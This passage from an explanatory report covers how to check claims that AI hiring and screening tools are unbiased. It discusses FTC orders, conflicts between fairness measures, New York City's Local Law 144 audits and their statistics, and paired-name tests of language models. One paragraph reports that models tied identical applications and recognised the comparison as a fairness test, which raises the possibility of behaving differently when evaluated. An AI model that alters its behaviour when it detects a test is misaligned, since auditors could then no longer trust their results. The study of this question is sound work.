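Both settlements give some idea of the evidence a public claim needs. The FTC explained that under the final order of August 2025, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim about the tool's effectiveness, so testing after a complaint arrives is too late. It must also keep that evidence. The FTC's order against IntelliVision is more detailed. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. The company must record the dates, methods and results, the number of images and of different people in them, any demographic information collected, and anything that contradicts the results. The order allows the company to rely on a third party's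 tests but does not require it to.

The orders bind only these two companies, and neither specifies a sample size or a maximum difference between groups. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standards for evidence about AI performance as still developing.

In 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer bring cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, but false advertising is a separate matter. The agency's proposed policy statement of July 2026 concerns AI companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed ideological aims. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, interprets even this as covering what companies claim about their models, not what the models produce. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy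 Statement*, criticises much of the proposal but agrees that express, falsifiable claims need evidence. He would limit enforcement to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system avoided specified data. Under this approach, a seller who publishes an impact ratio of 0.8 is at less risk of FTC action than one who advertises "zero bias" with a ratio of 0.95.

### Choosing among fairness measures

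The measure is the hardest part of the claim to settle, because the same model can be biased by one reasonable measure and unbiased by another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both claims correct.

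She defines four measures, each of which has a counterpart in hiring. "Suitable" here means that the applicant would do the job well.

| Measure | What it requires of the screening model |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Women and men pass at the same rate, so the demographic parity gap is zero |
| Predictive parity | Among those who pass, the same share of women and men are suitable |
| Error rate balance | Unsuitable women and men pass equally often, and suitable women and men fail equally often |
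| Calibration | A given score, such as 60, means the same chance of being suitable for a woman as for a man |

Predictive parity and error rate balance conflict whenever suitability is more common in one group than the other, unless the model never passes an unsuitable applicant. A short derivation shows why. For a group of N applicants, four quantities matter:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that is suitable.
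- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those who pass who are suitable.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model passes.

The group has N × p suitable applicants, and the model passes N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV suitable people who pass, 1 − PPV unsuitable people pass as well. The number of unsuitable applicants who pass is therefore N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the total number of unsuitable applicants, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

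FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for women and men, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must therefore differ too, however well the developer has built the model.

Suppose that in a new batch of applicants, 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are suitable, and that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups.

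| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 350 | 210 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 150 | 90 |
| All who pass | 500 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A seller can truthfully advertise that a pass is equally reliable for women and men and that the model rejects suitable women and men equally often. A critic can reply that an unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to pass as an unsuitable woman, and that the impact ratio is only 0.6. In the original batch, if 500 men and 400 women were suitable and PPV and FNR were again 0.7 and 0.3, the model would pass exactly 500 men and 400 women, with false positive rates of 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women.

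The developer could remove the difference in false positive rates. If the model passed 210 unsuitable women in the new batch instead of 90, the rate for women would also be 0.30. But then only half of the women who passed would be suitable, compared with 70 per cent of the men, and a recruiter who noticed this would have a reason to trust a pass less when the candidate was a woman.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity could not have had equal error rates. A false positive there can lead to a harsher sentence, whereas in hiring it gives an applicant an undeserved chance. Chouldechova summarises a related conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues found for scores. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average for women and men both among suitable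 applicants and among unsuitable ones.

Some people think these results matter less in practice than they seem to, because nobody needs exact equality. Suppose differences of up to five percentage points are acceptable and the base rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The men's figures can stay at a PPV of 0.70, an FNR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.30, while the women's are 0.65, 0.30 and 0.25. All three differences are within the limit. This works only when the base rates are fairly close. If the women's base rate were 0.3, the same tolerance would allow them a false positive rate of at most about 0.17, far below the men's 0.30.

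Another reply is that how a model is used often makes one fairness measure matter most. Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside for predicting reoffending, but considers it well suited to hiring, where the law may call for similar selection rates. An employer who has to report impact ratios does not need to resolve the dispute about COMPAS first. But this reply works only if someone has chosen a measure and can defend the choice.

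The base rates may also be wrong. If managers underrate women, an employer's records may put the share of suitable women at 0.3 when it is really 0.5, and part of the apparent conflict between measures comes from the records. Correcting the records may then do more good than arguing about measures, but the developer has to show that they are wrong.

In hiring, an employer doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed. It can estimate positive predictive value from the people it hires, at least roughly, but it cannot calculate false positive or false negative rates from its own records alone. Anyone claiming equal error rates should therefore explain where the missing outcomes came from.

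Even with these replies, an auditor cannot certify a model as fair without naming a measure. The auditor can calculate several measures but cannot learn from the data which one an employer ought to satisfy. The certificate should therefore name the measure, who chose it and why. Whoever is responsible for the decisions is best placed to give that reason. In the screening case, that is the employer, within the limits of the law.

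### Claims about process and claims about results

All the claims so far concern results. A developer can instead make a claim about its process, such as "Before each release in 2026, we calculated selection rates by sex on at least 1,000 applications per group, and a named manager approved every release with an impact ratio below 0.8." An auditor can check this against dated records without running the model.

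The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation sets up, runs and keeps improving an AI management system. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

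The certificate also gives no direct information about the bias of any particular model. Suppose two developers hold it. One withholds any version with an impact ratio below 0.9. The other measures a ratio of 0.6, records why it considers the risk acceptable, and releases the model. Both could have followed their procedures, because the standard sets no minimum ratio.

There are still good reasons to certify processes. A test of version 3 loses much of its value when version 4 is released, but a company that tests every release will also test version 4. A developer with hundreds of customers may be unable to commission an outside test for each one, but a single certifier can examine the procedure the developer uses for all of them. The process also affects whether test results deserve trust, because it includes deciding which branches' applications go into the data and what happens when a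 result is bad.

A certificate based on a shared standard and recognised in several countries would also spare a developer from answering the same questions about its management for each buyer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes companies that do not know which of the many AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check them. However, evidence is lacking that certified companies build less biased models. Until it exists, a buyer has good reason to ask for both the process certificate and the selection rates.

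### A trial on a single system

Autischer and colleagues tried a different tool, the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It works like a long questionnaire about one AI system and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They applied it to software for an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotions on a viewer's face. They rebuilt the software, improved it and assessed it themselves. They call this self-certification, although in ISO and IEC's terms the result is a declaration.

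The first version chose the right one of four emotions in about 54 per cent of cases. But technical testing showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it assigned equal probability to all four emotions. The team also could not check for bias, because the images came without information about sex, race or age. Answering the catalogue's questions led the researchers to estimate these characteristics with software, add more images and train a larger model. This supports the case for process, since preparing for an assessment improved the system.

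The new version reached an accuracy of 68.19 per cent, above the minimum of 60 per cent. Its confidence rose to 78.7 per cent. If that figure is an average over all its answers, the model is now overconfident by about ten percentage points.

The system's accuracy was 69.78 per cent for women and 66.22 per cent for men, and nearly 70 per cent for white people, 67 per cent for Asian people and 62 per cent for African Americans. The researchers called the largest racial gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable, but gave no numerical limit. The system would pass if the limit were ten points but fail if it were five. Even equal accuracy would not have shown that the system was unbiased, since a model can be right equally often for two groups and still misclassify calm as anger more often in one of them.

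For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61 per cent, more than 22 percentage points below the younger groups. The team could not find more training images of older people and noted that they were not the installation's main audience. It said the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. Accepting this gap is reasonable for an art installation, but the gap does not fit the paper's summary of the result as "comprehensive fairness across demographic groups". The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time, so their work provides no evidence about transparency.

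An assessment of this kind still gives a buyer figures that a management certificate does not contain, including the figure for people over 70. To make the fairness result a testable claim, the team would have to name the version and the test images, limit the claim to visitors under 70, and set the largest acceptable gap in accuracy before running the test.

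## Measuring bias from decision records

To check a claim about selection rates, an auditor needs a record of each decision and the applicant's group. The calculation takes minutes, and most problems come from the records. There may be too few of them, they may not show every applicant's sex, or they may come from another employer. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires such audits, and the audits published since then show how common these problems are.

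### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

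The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer's notice to candidates must explain how they can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that officially gives the screening score the same weight as a work history check is therefore exempt, even if its recruiters look at little except the score. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

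Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, the employer does not have to act on the results. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 satisfies the law as well as one with a ratio of 1, provided the employer publishes the figure. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination complaints.

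An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Tool developers have no duty to commission an audit, although many do because their customers need one.

### Collecting the records

The auditor of the screening model would start with a list of every application that version 3 assessed in March, including the outcome and the applicant's sex. The auditor should also compare this list with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails the employer sent. If the employer sent 2,600 emails and the list has 2,000 applications, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 600 before calculating a ratio.

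Local Law 144 audits compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic groups that US employers report to the federal government, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The combinations can reveal a difference that doesn't show up when sex and race are compared separately. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and a model passes 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Men and women pass at the same rate, and so do Black and white applicants, but Black women pass at two thirds of the rate for Black men.

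Auditors may not guess an applicant's sex or race from a name or use software to infer it. This keeps wrong guesses out of the figures but leaves more applicants in the "unknown" category.

The records should normally be historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use. Most of them can come from employers other than the one publishing the audit. Several employers can pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and each can rely on the combined result if it contributed some data (the rule sets no minimum) or has never used the tool.

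Pooling records from several employers can hide a difference in pass rates at one of them. Suppose the screening employer adds its 2,000 applications to those of a larger company where the same model passed 2,000 of 4,000 men and 2,000 of 4,000 women. In the pooled records, 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,400 of 5,000 women passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. Both companies can publish this figure, although the ratio at the screening employer is still 0.8.

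Pooling can also create a difference that exists at neither employer. Suppose one company passes 80 per cent of both its 900 male and its 100 female applicants, and another passes 20 per cent of both its 100 male and its 900 female applicants. Each passes men and women at the same rate, but together they pass 740 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women, so the women's pass rate is about 0.35 times the men's. An auditor who has pooled data should therefore publish the results for each employer, or at least check that they are similar.

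Readers of the New York audits can rarely make that check. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, with no explanation.

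When there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the law allows auditors to use test data, meaning any data that is not historical data. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from. Of the reports Gerchick and colleagues studied, 75 per cent used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. They could not identify the type in the remaining 9 per cent.

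Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores have no connection with sex or race, so with enough of them every group does about equally well, and the impact ratios are close to 1 whether or not the real tool is fair. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. Test data is informative only if the auditor runs realistic applications through the actual model.

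### Computing the rates

For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios as for the screening model. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. This allows an audit even when employers use different pass marks, but the result may not match what happens to applicants. Suppose the median is a little below the employer's pass mark of 60, and 520 of the 1,000 men and 480 of the 1,000 women score above the median. The ratio of scoring rates is 480/520, or about 0.92, while the ratio of pass rates is 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences across the whole range of scores. A buyer can also ask for the ratio at its own pass mark.

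Under the city's formula, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. But 54 per cent of the audits in the study had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these audits came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of aggregating results sometimes made a different group the basis for comparison. In some other audits, the published selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table.

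The meaning of the ratio also depends on whether selection is good for the applicant. The study includes software that flags suspected plagiarism in hiring tests. If such a tool flagged 10 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men, the formula would give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.5, even though the women would be at a disadvantage.

### Allowing for chance

As evidence about future applicants, the March ratio of 0.8 is only an estimate. A confidence interval shows how uncertain it is.

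Let R be the impact ratio. Let a be the number of women who passed out of n, and b the number of men who passed out of m. The usual formula first finds the standard error of the logarithm of R, a measure of how much that logarithm tends to vary from sample to sample:

SE = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

The 95 per cent interval then runs from R ÷ e^(1.96 × SE) to R × e^(1.96 × SE). The logarithm is useful because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

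For the screening model:

SE = √(1/400 − 1/1,000 + 1/500 − 1/1,000) = √0.0025 = 0.05

Since e^(1.96 × 0.05) is about 1.10, the interval runs from 0.8/1.10 to 0.8 × 1.10, or from about 0.73 to 0.88. If an auditor repeated the calculation for many batches of similar applicants, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The next table shows how the interval changes with the number of applicants when the selection rates stay at 0.5 and 0.4.

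| Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 1,000 applicants per group, the whole interval is below 1, so the difference between women and men is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval includes values above and below 0.8, so the auditor cannot tell whether the true ratio meets the four-fifths rule. With 100 applicants per group, the auditor cannot rule out that the model passes women at the same rate as men, or at a higher rate.

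A developer can claim a ratio of at least 0.8 for future applicants only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.8. If 500 of 1,000 men pass, at least 440 of 1,000 women must pass, which gives a measured ratio of 0.88. With fewer applicants, the measured ratio would have to be higher.

The formula assumes that the applications are independent. If the 1,000 applications came from 600 women, many of whom applied several times, the interval is too narrow. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups.

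Local Law 144 does not require confidence intervals, but an example in DCWP's rule shows why they would help. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 50 per cent for the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women and 75 per cent for the 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.67. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.24 to 1.85, so the ratio provides almost no evidence of how the tool treats such women.

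Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. A group of four people out of 168 makes up 2.4 per cent, so the auditor has to include it. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though the estimate for that group would be very precise. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

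Comparing many groups can also make an unbiased tool appear biased. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations, and the auditor compares each one's pass rate with the highest. Suppose each combination has 100 applicants and the tool passes every applicant with a probability of one half. By chance alone, the observed pass rates would typically range from about 41.5 to 58.5 per cent. The lowest impact ratio would then be about 0.71, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

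This affects how to read one of the main results in *Auditing the Audits*, that 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios probably reflect small groups and the number of comparisons. The paper also treats the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets. Of these sets, 23 per cent contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was a comparison by sex alone. But chance is unlikely to explain all the low ratios, because in 41 per cent of the sets that had one, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths of that for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

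### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Suppose the employer finds another 500 March applications from people who did not state their sex. The auditor could leave them out and still report 0.8. That figure would be correct for the other 2,000 applicants, but the figure for all 2,500 might be different.

Gerchick and colleagues use a simple bound to show how wrong it might be. They assume that all x people with missing information belong to one group, and that the selection rates of the other groups stay the same. If a of the n known members of the group passed, its true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

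a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x)

If the 500 missing applicants were all women, the selection rate for women would be between 400/1,500 (about 0.27) if none of them passed and 900/1,500 (0.6) if all of them did. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between about 0.53 and 1.20. If the ratio were above 1, women would be the most selected group, and the auditor would instead report a ratio below 1 for men.

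This range reflects missing data and is more than four times as wide as the confidence interval, which reflects sampling error. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't narrow this range if the same share of applicants still leave the question blank.

The worst case is slightly worse than the bound. If some of the 500 were women who failed and the rest were men who passed, the ratio could drop to about 0.52, because the men's rate would rise as the women's fell. If they were instead women who passed and men who failed, the ratio could rise to about 1.30.

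An auditor with the decision records can be more precise, since the records show how many of the 500 passed. Suppose 225 did. If all 500 were women, the rate for women would be 625/1,500 and the impact ratio would be about 0.83, a single figure instead of a wide range. The ratio could still be as low as 0.53 if the 275 people who failed were all women and the 225 who passed were all men. But the model would then have rejected every woman who did not state her sex while passing 40 per cent of those who did. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish results for applicants with unknown characteristics, which Local Law 144 does not require.

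In 83 per cent of the New York audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated bounds on the impact ratios for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70 per cent of these ratios.

The 70 per cent figure is the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, not the share that were. It allows for all the missing applicants belonging to one group, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. In the screening case, 250 of the 500 would be women under this assumption, and their impact ratio would be between 0.64 and 1.04.

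Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. People who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race or sex. If so, even the milder assumption is wrong. The practical remedy is to get more applicants to answer, for example by telling them that recruiters will not see the information.

### Reporting the result

The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the number of people in an unknown category. These requirements are good because a reader can use the figures to calculate the confidence intervals and the missing-data bounds without the auditor's help.

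Many employers' published audits leave out information that readers need. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86 per cent of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62 per cent they could not identify the job, which employers do not have to state. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. Some employers and auditors also posted the new report at the old one's web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

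A useful summary for the screening model would be short:

"From 1 to 31 March 2026, version 3 assessed 2,500 applications for warehouse jobs at this employer, with a pass mark of 60. It passed 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.8 (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.88). The sex of the other 500 applicants is unknown, and 225 of them passed. If all 500 were women, the ratio would be 0.83."

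The impact ratio describes the outcomes in one pool of applicants over one month but does not explain them. Suppose the model passes only applicants with a forklift licence, and 500 of the men and 400 of the women have one. The whole difference then comes from the licences, and the ratio is 0.8 whatever the job is. If the job involves driving a forklift, the employer has a good reason to ask for a licence. If it involves packing boxes, the model excludes people for no good reason, and more of them are women than men.

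US civil rights law has long been concerned with this distinction. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An auditor would need evidence about the job and how people perform in it to answer that, and a list of decisions does not contain that evidence.

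The summary also omits age, disability and pregnancy, which Local Law 144 does not cover. It does not show what would happen at another employer with different applicants or a pass mark of 70.

Some companies have claimed far more than their audits can support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not seem to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point.

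### How the city has enforced the law

Audits were hard to find in the first months after July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, but they spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some. According to Consumer Reports, which took part in the research, 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law at the time, and these accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

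The low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the report where it is hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

The published audits may come disproportionately from employers whose tools did well, which would limit what they can show about hiring tools in general. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. (This is compatible with the later study's finding that 53 per cent of audits had at least one low ratio, since each audit contains many ratios.) But employers with bad results have a financial reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put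 the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

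Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They were grounds for investigation, and the state's auditors did not establish that each one broke the law.

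DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak method for this law because an applicant who receives no notice usually cannot know that a tool rejected her. The state's auditors also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Sources disagree about whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But DCWP received so few complaints that this is only weak evidence of broad compliance.

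DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, check whether companies renew their audits every year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it may look at some.

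The city has since gained more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and staff for DCWP, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

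Outsiders still cannot easily tell how much has changed with Local Law 144. In August 2026, the city's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to file a complaint but listed neither the published audits nor any penalties. It still gave July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

### The case for the law

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls Local Law 144 the first law of its kind in the country. The law's main achievement is that it made figures public. Job applicants in New York can read the selection rates, though these may be hard to find. The EU's AI Act will require developers of hiring tools to keep signed test reports, but mainly for the authorities.

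Researchers can read the audits too, and the strongest criticisms of them rest on information that the law forced employers to publish. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate missing-data bounds only because the rule requires employers to disclose how many applicants are in an unknown category. They have released their data and code, so others can check the results and add later audits. The law also created a market for independent auditors, as Consumer Reports notes, and gave them practice in a field with few settled methods.

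Several of the law's faults would be easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to a public register, keep old reports available, and state the version of the tool and the period the data covers. Reporting confidence intervals and the pass rate of applicants with unknown characteristics would add two or three columns to a table auditors must already produce.

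A pass mark would give the audits consequences, which many critics want, but it would do little good until the city set standards for the data. If the city required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every combination of sex and race, fair tools would often fail because of chance differences in small groups, and a tool audited with random scores for a large enough number of invented applicants would pass.

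## Testing general-purpose language models for bias

An audit like New York's starts with a list of past decisions, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose language model, because customers use it for tasks as different as drafting emails, writing code and sorting job applications. The model has no fixed population of applicants, and "passing" has no meaning until a customer writes a prompt, the instructions that define the task. Testers therefore make up their own inputs. Some give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the answers. Others use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, to measure how often the model relies on stereotypes.

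### Paired prompts

Paired prompts come from labour economics, where researchers have long sent employers matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

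This produced 24,024 pairs per model. Only the pairs with one "yes" and one "no" affect the gap between the groups. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the white-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. A tester who used 1,000 pairs and found the same pattern would get an interval from about 0.6 to 3.6 points.

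Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The average gap can understate how often a name changes the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 3.0 points, but the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of those differences favoured the Black-named candidate and about 1,460 the white-named one. A report should give the number in each direction, because a gap of zero can mean that names never change the answer or that they change it equally often each way. It should also state how often the answer changes when the tester sends the same prompt twice, since some of the differences may be random.

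A paired test and an impact ratio measure different things. Suppose an employer screens applications using a general-purpose model with a hiring prompt, then reruns the 1,000 women's applications under men's names. If 405 pass instead of 400, the names account for only five of the 100 places by which women trail men. The other 95 come from the content of the applications, such as gaps in employment. The developer could truthfully report that names have almost no effect, even though the model's impact ratio is 0.8.

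### How the test changes the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a similar test on five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned contrasts between groups. In hiring, the shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

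In the ranking tests, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. In standardised terms, that is about twice the largest effect for any group, though the estimates are too imprecise to show reliably that position matters more. When the models ranked applications that were identical except for the name, they declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what such a comparison was for, they described it as a fairness test in 89 per cent of cases. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, and such a comparison gives the auditor no information.

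A result of "no difference" is trustworthy only if the test could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting differences of known size in the data. Their method recovered large differences well but was unreliable for differences as small as those in dispute. They warn against treating their result as a fairness certificate, and this caution is justified because they used only 12 base applications in each field.

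Adding realistic detail to a prompt can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when short hiring prompts told models not to discriminate. When they kept these warnings but added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. An employer's real prompt will probably be closer to the detailed version.

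Changing the language does not necessarily remove a gap either. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs in Japanese, even after being told to disregard names and gender. The evidence from India is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often and another in which names signalling caste, gender or region had no significant effect.

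The direction of bias can depend on what the tester asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history but different signs of sex and ethnicity. They asked five models to estimate a salary, among other tasks. All five gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, whereas most of the models in the study by Gao and colleagues favoured women for an interview. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Keita and colleagues also described men and women in different words, such as "technical" and "understanding". They repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same descriptions for both sexes. Male names and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it cast the model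 as a senior HR expert.

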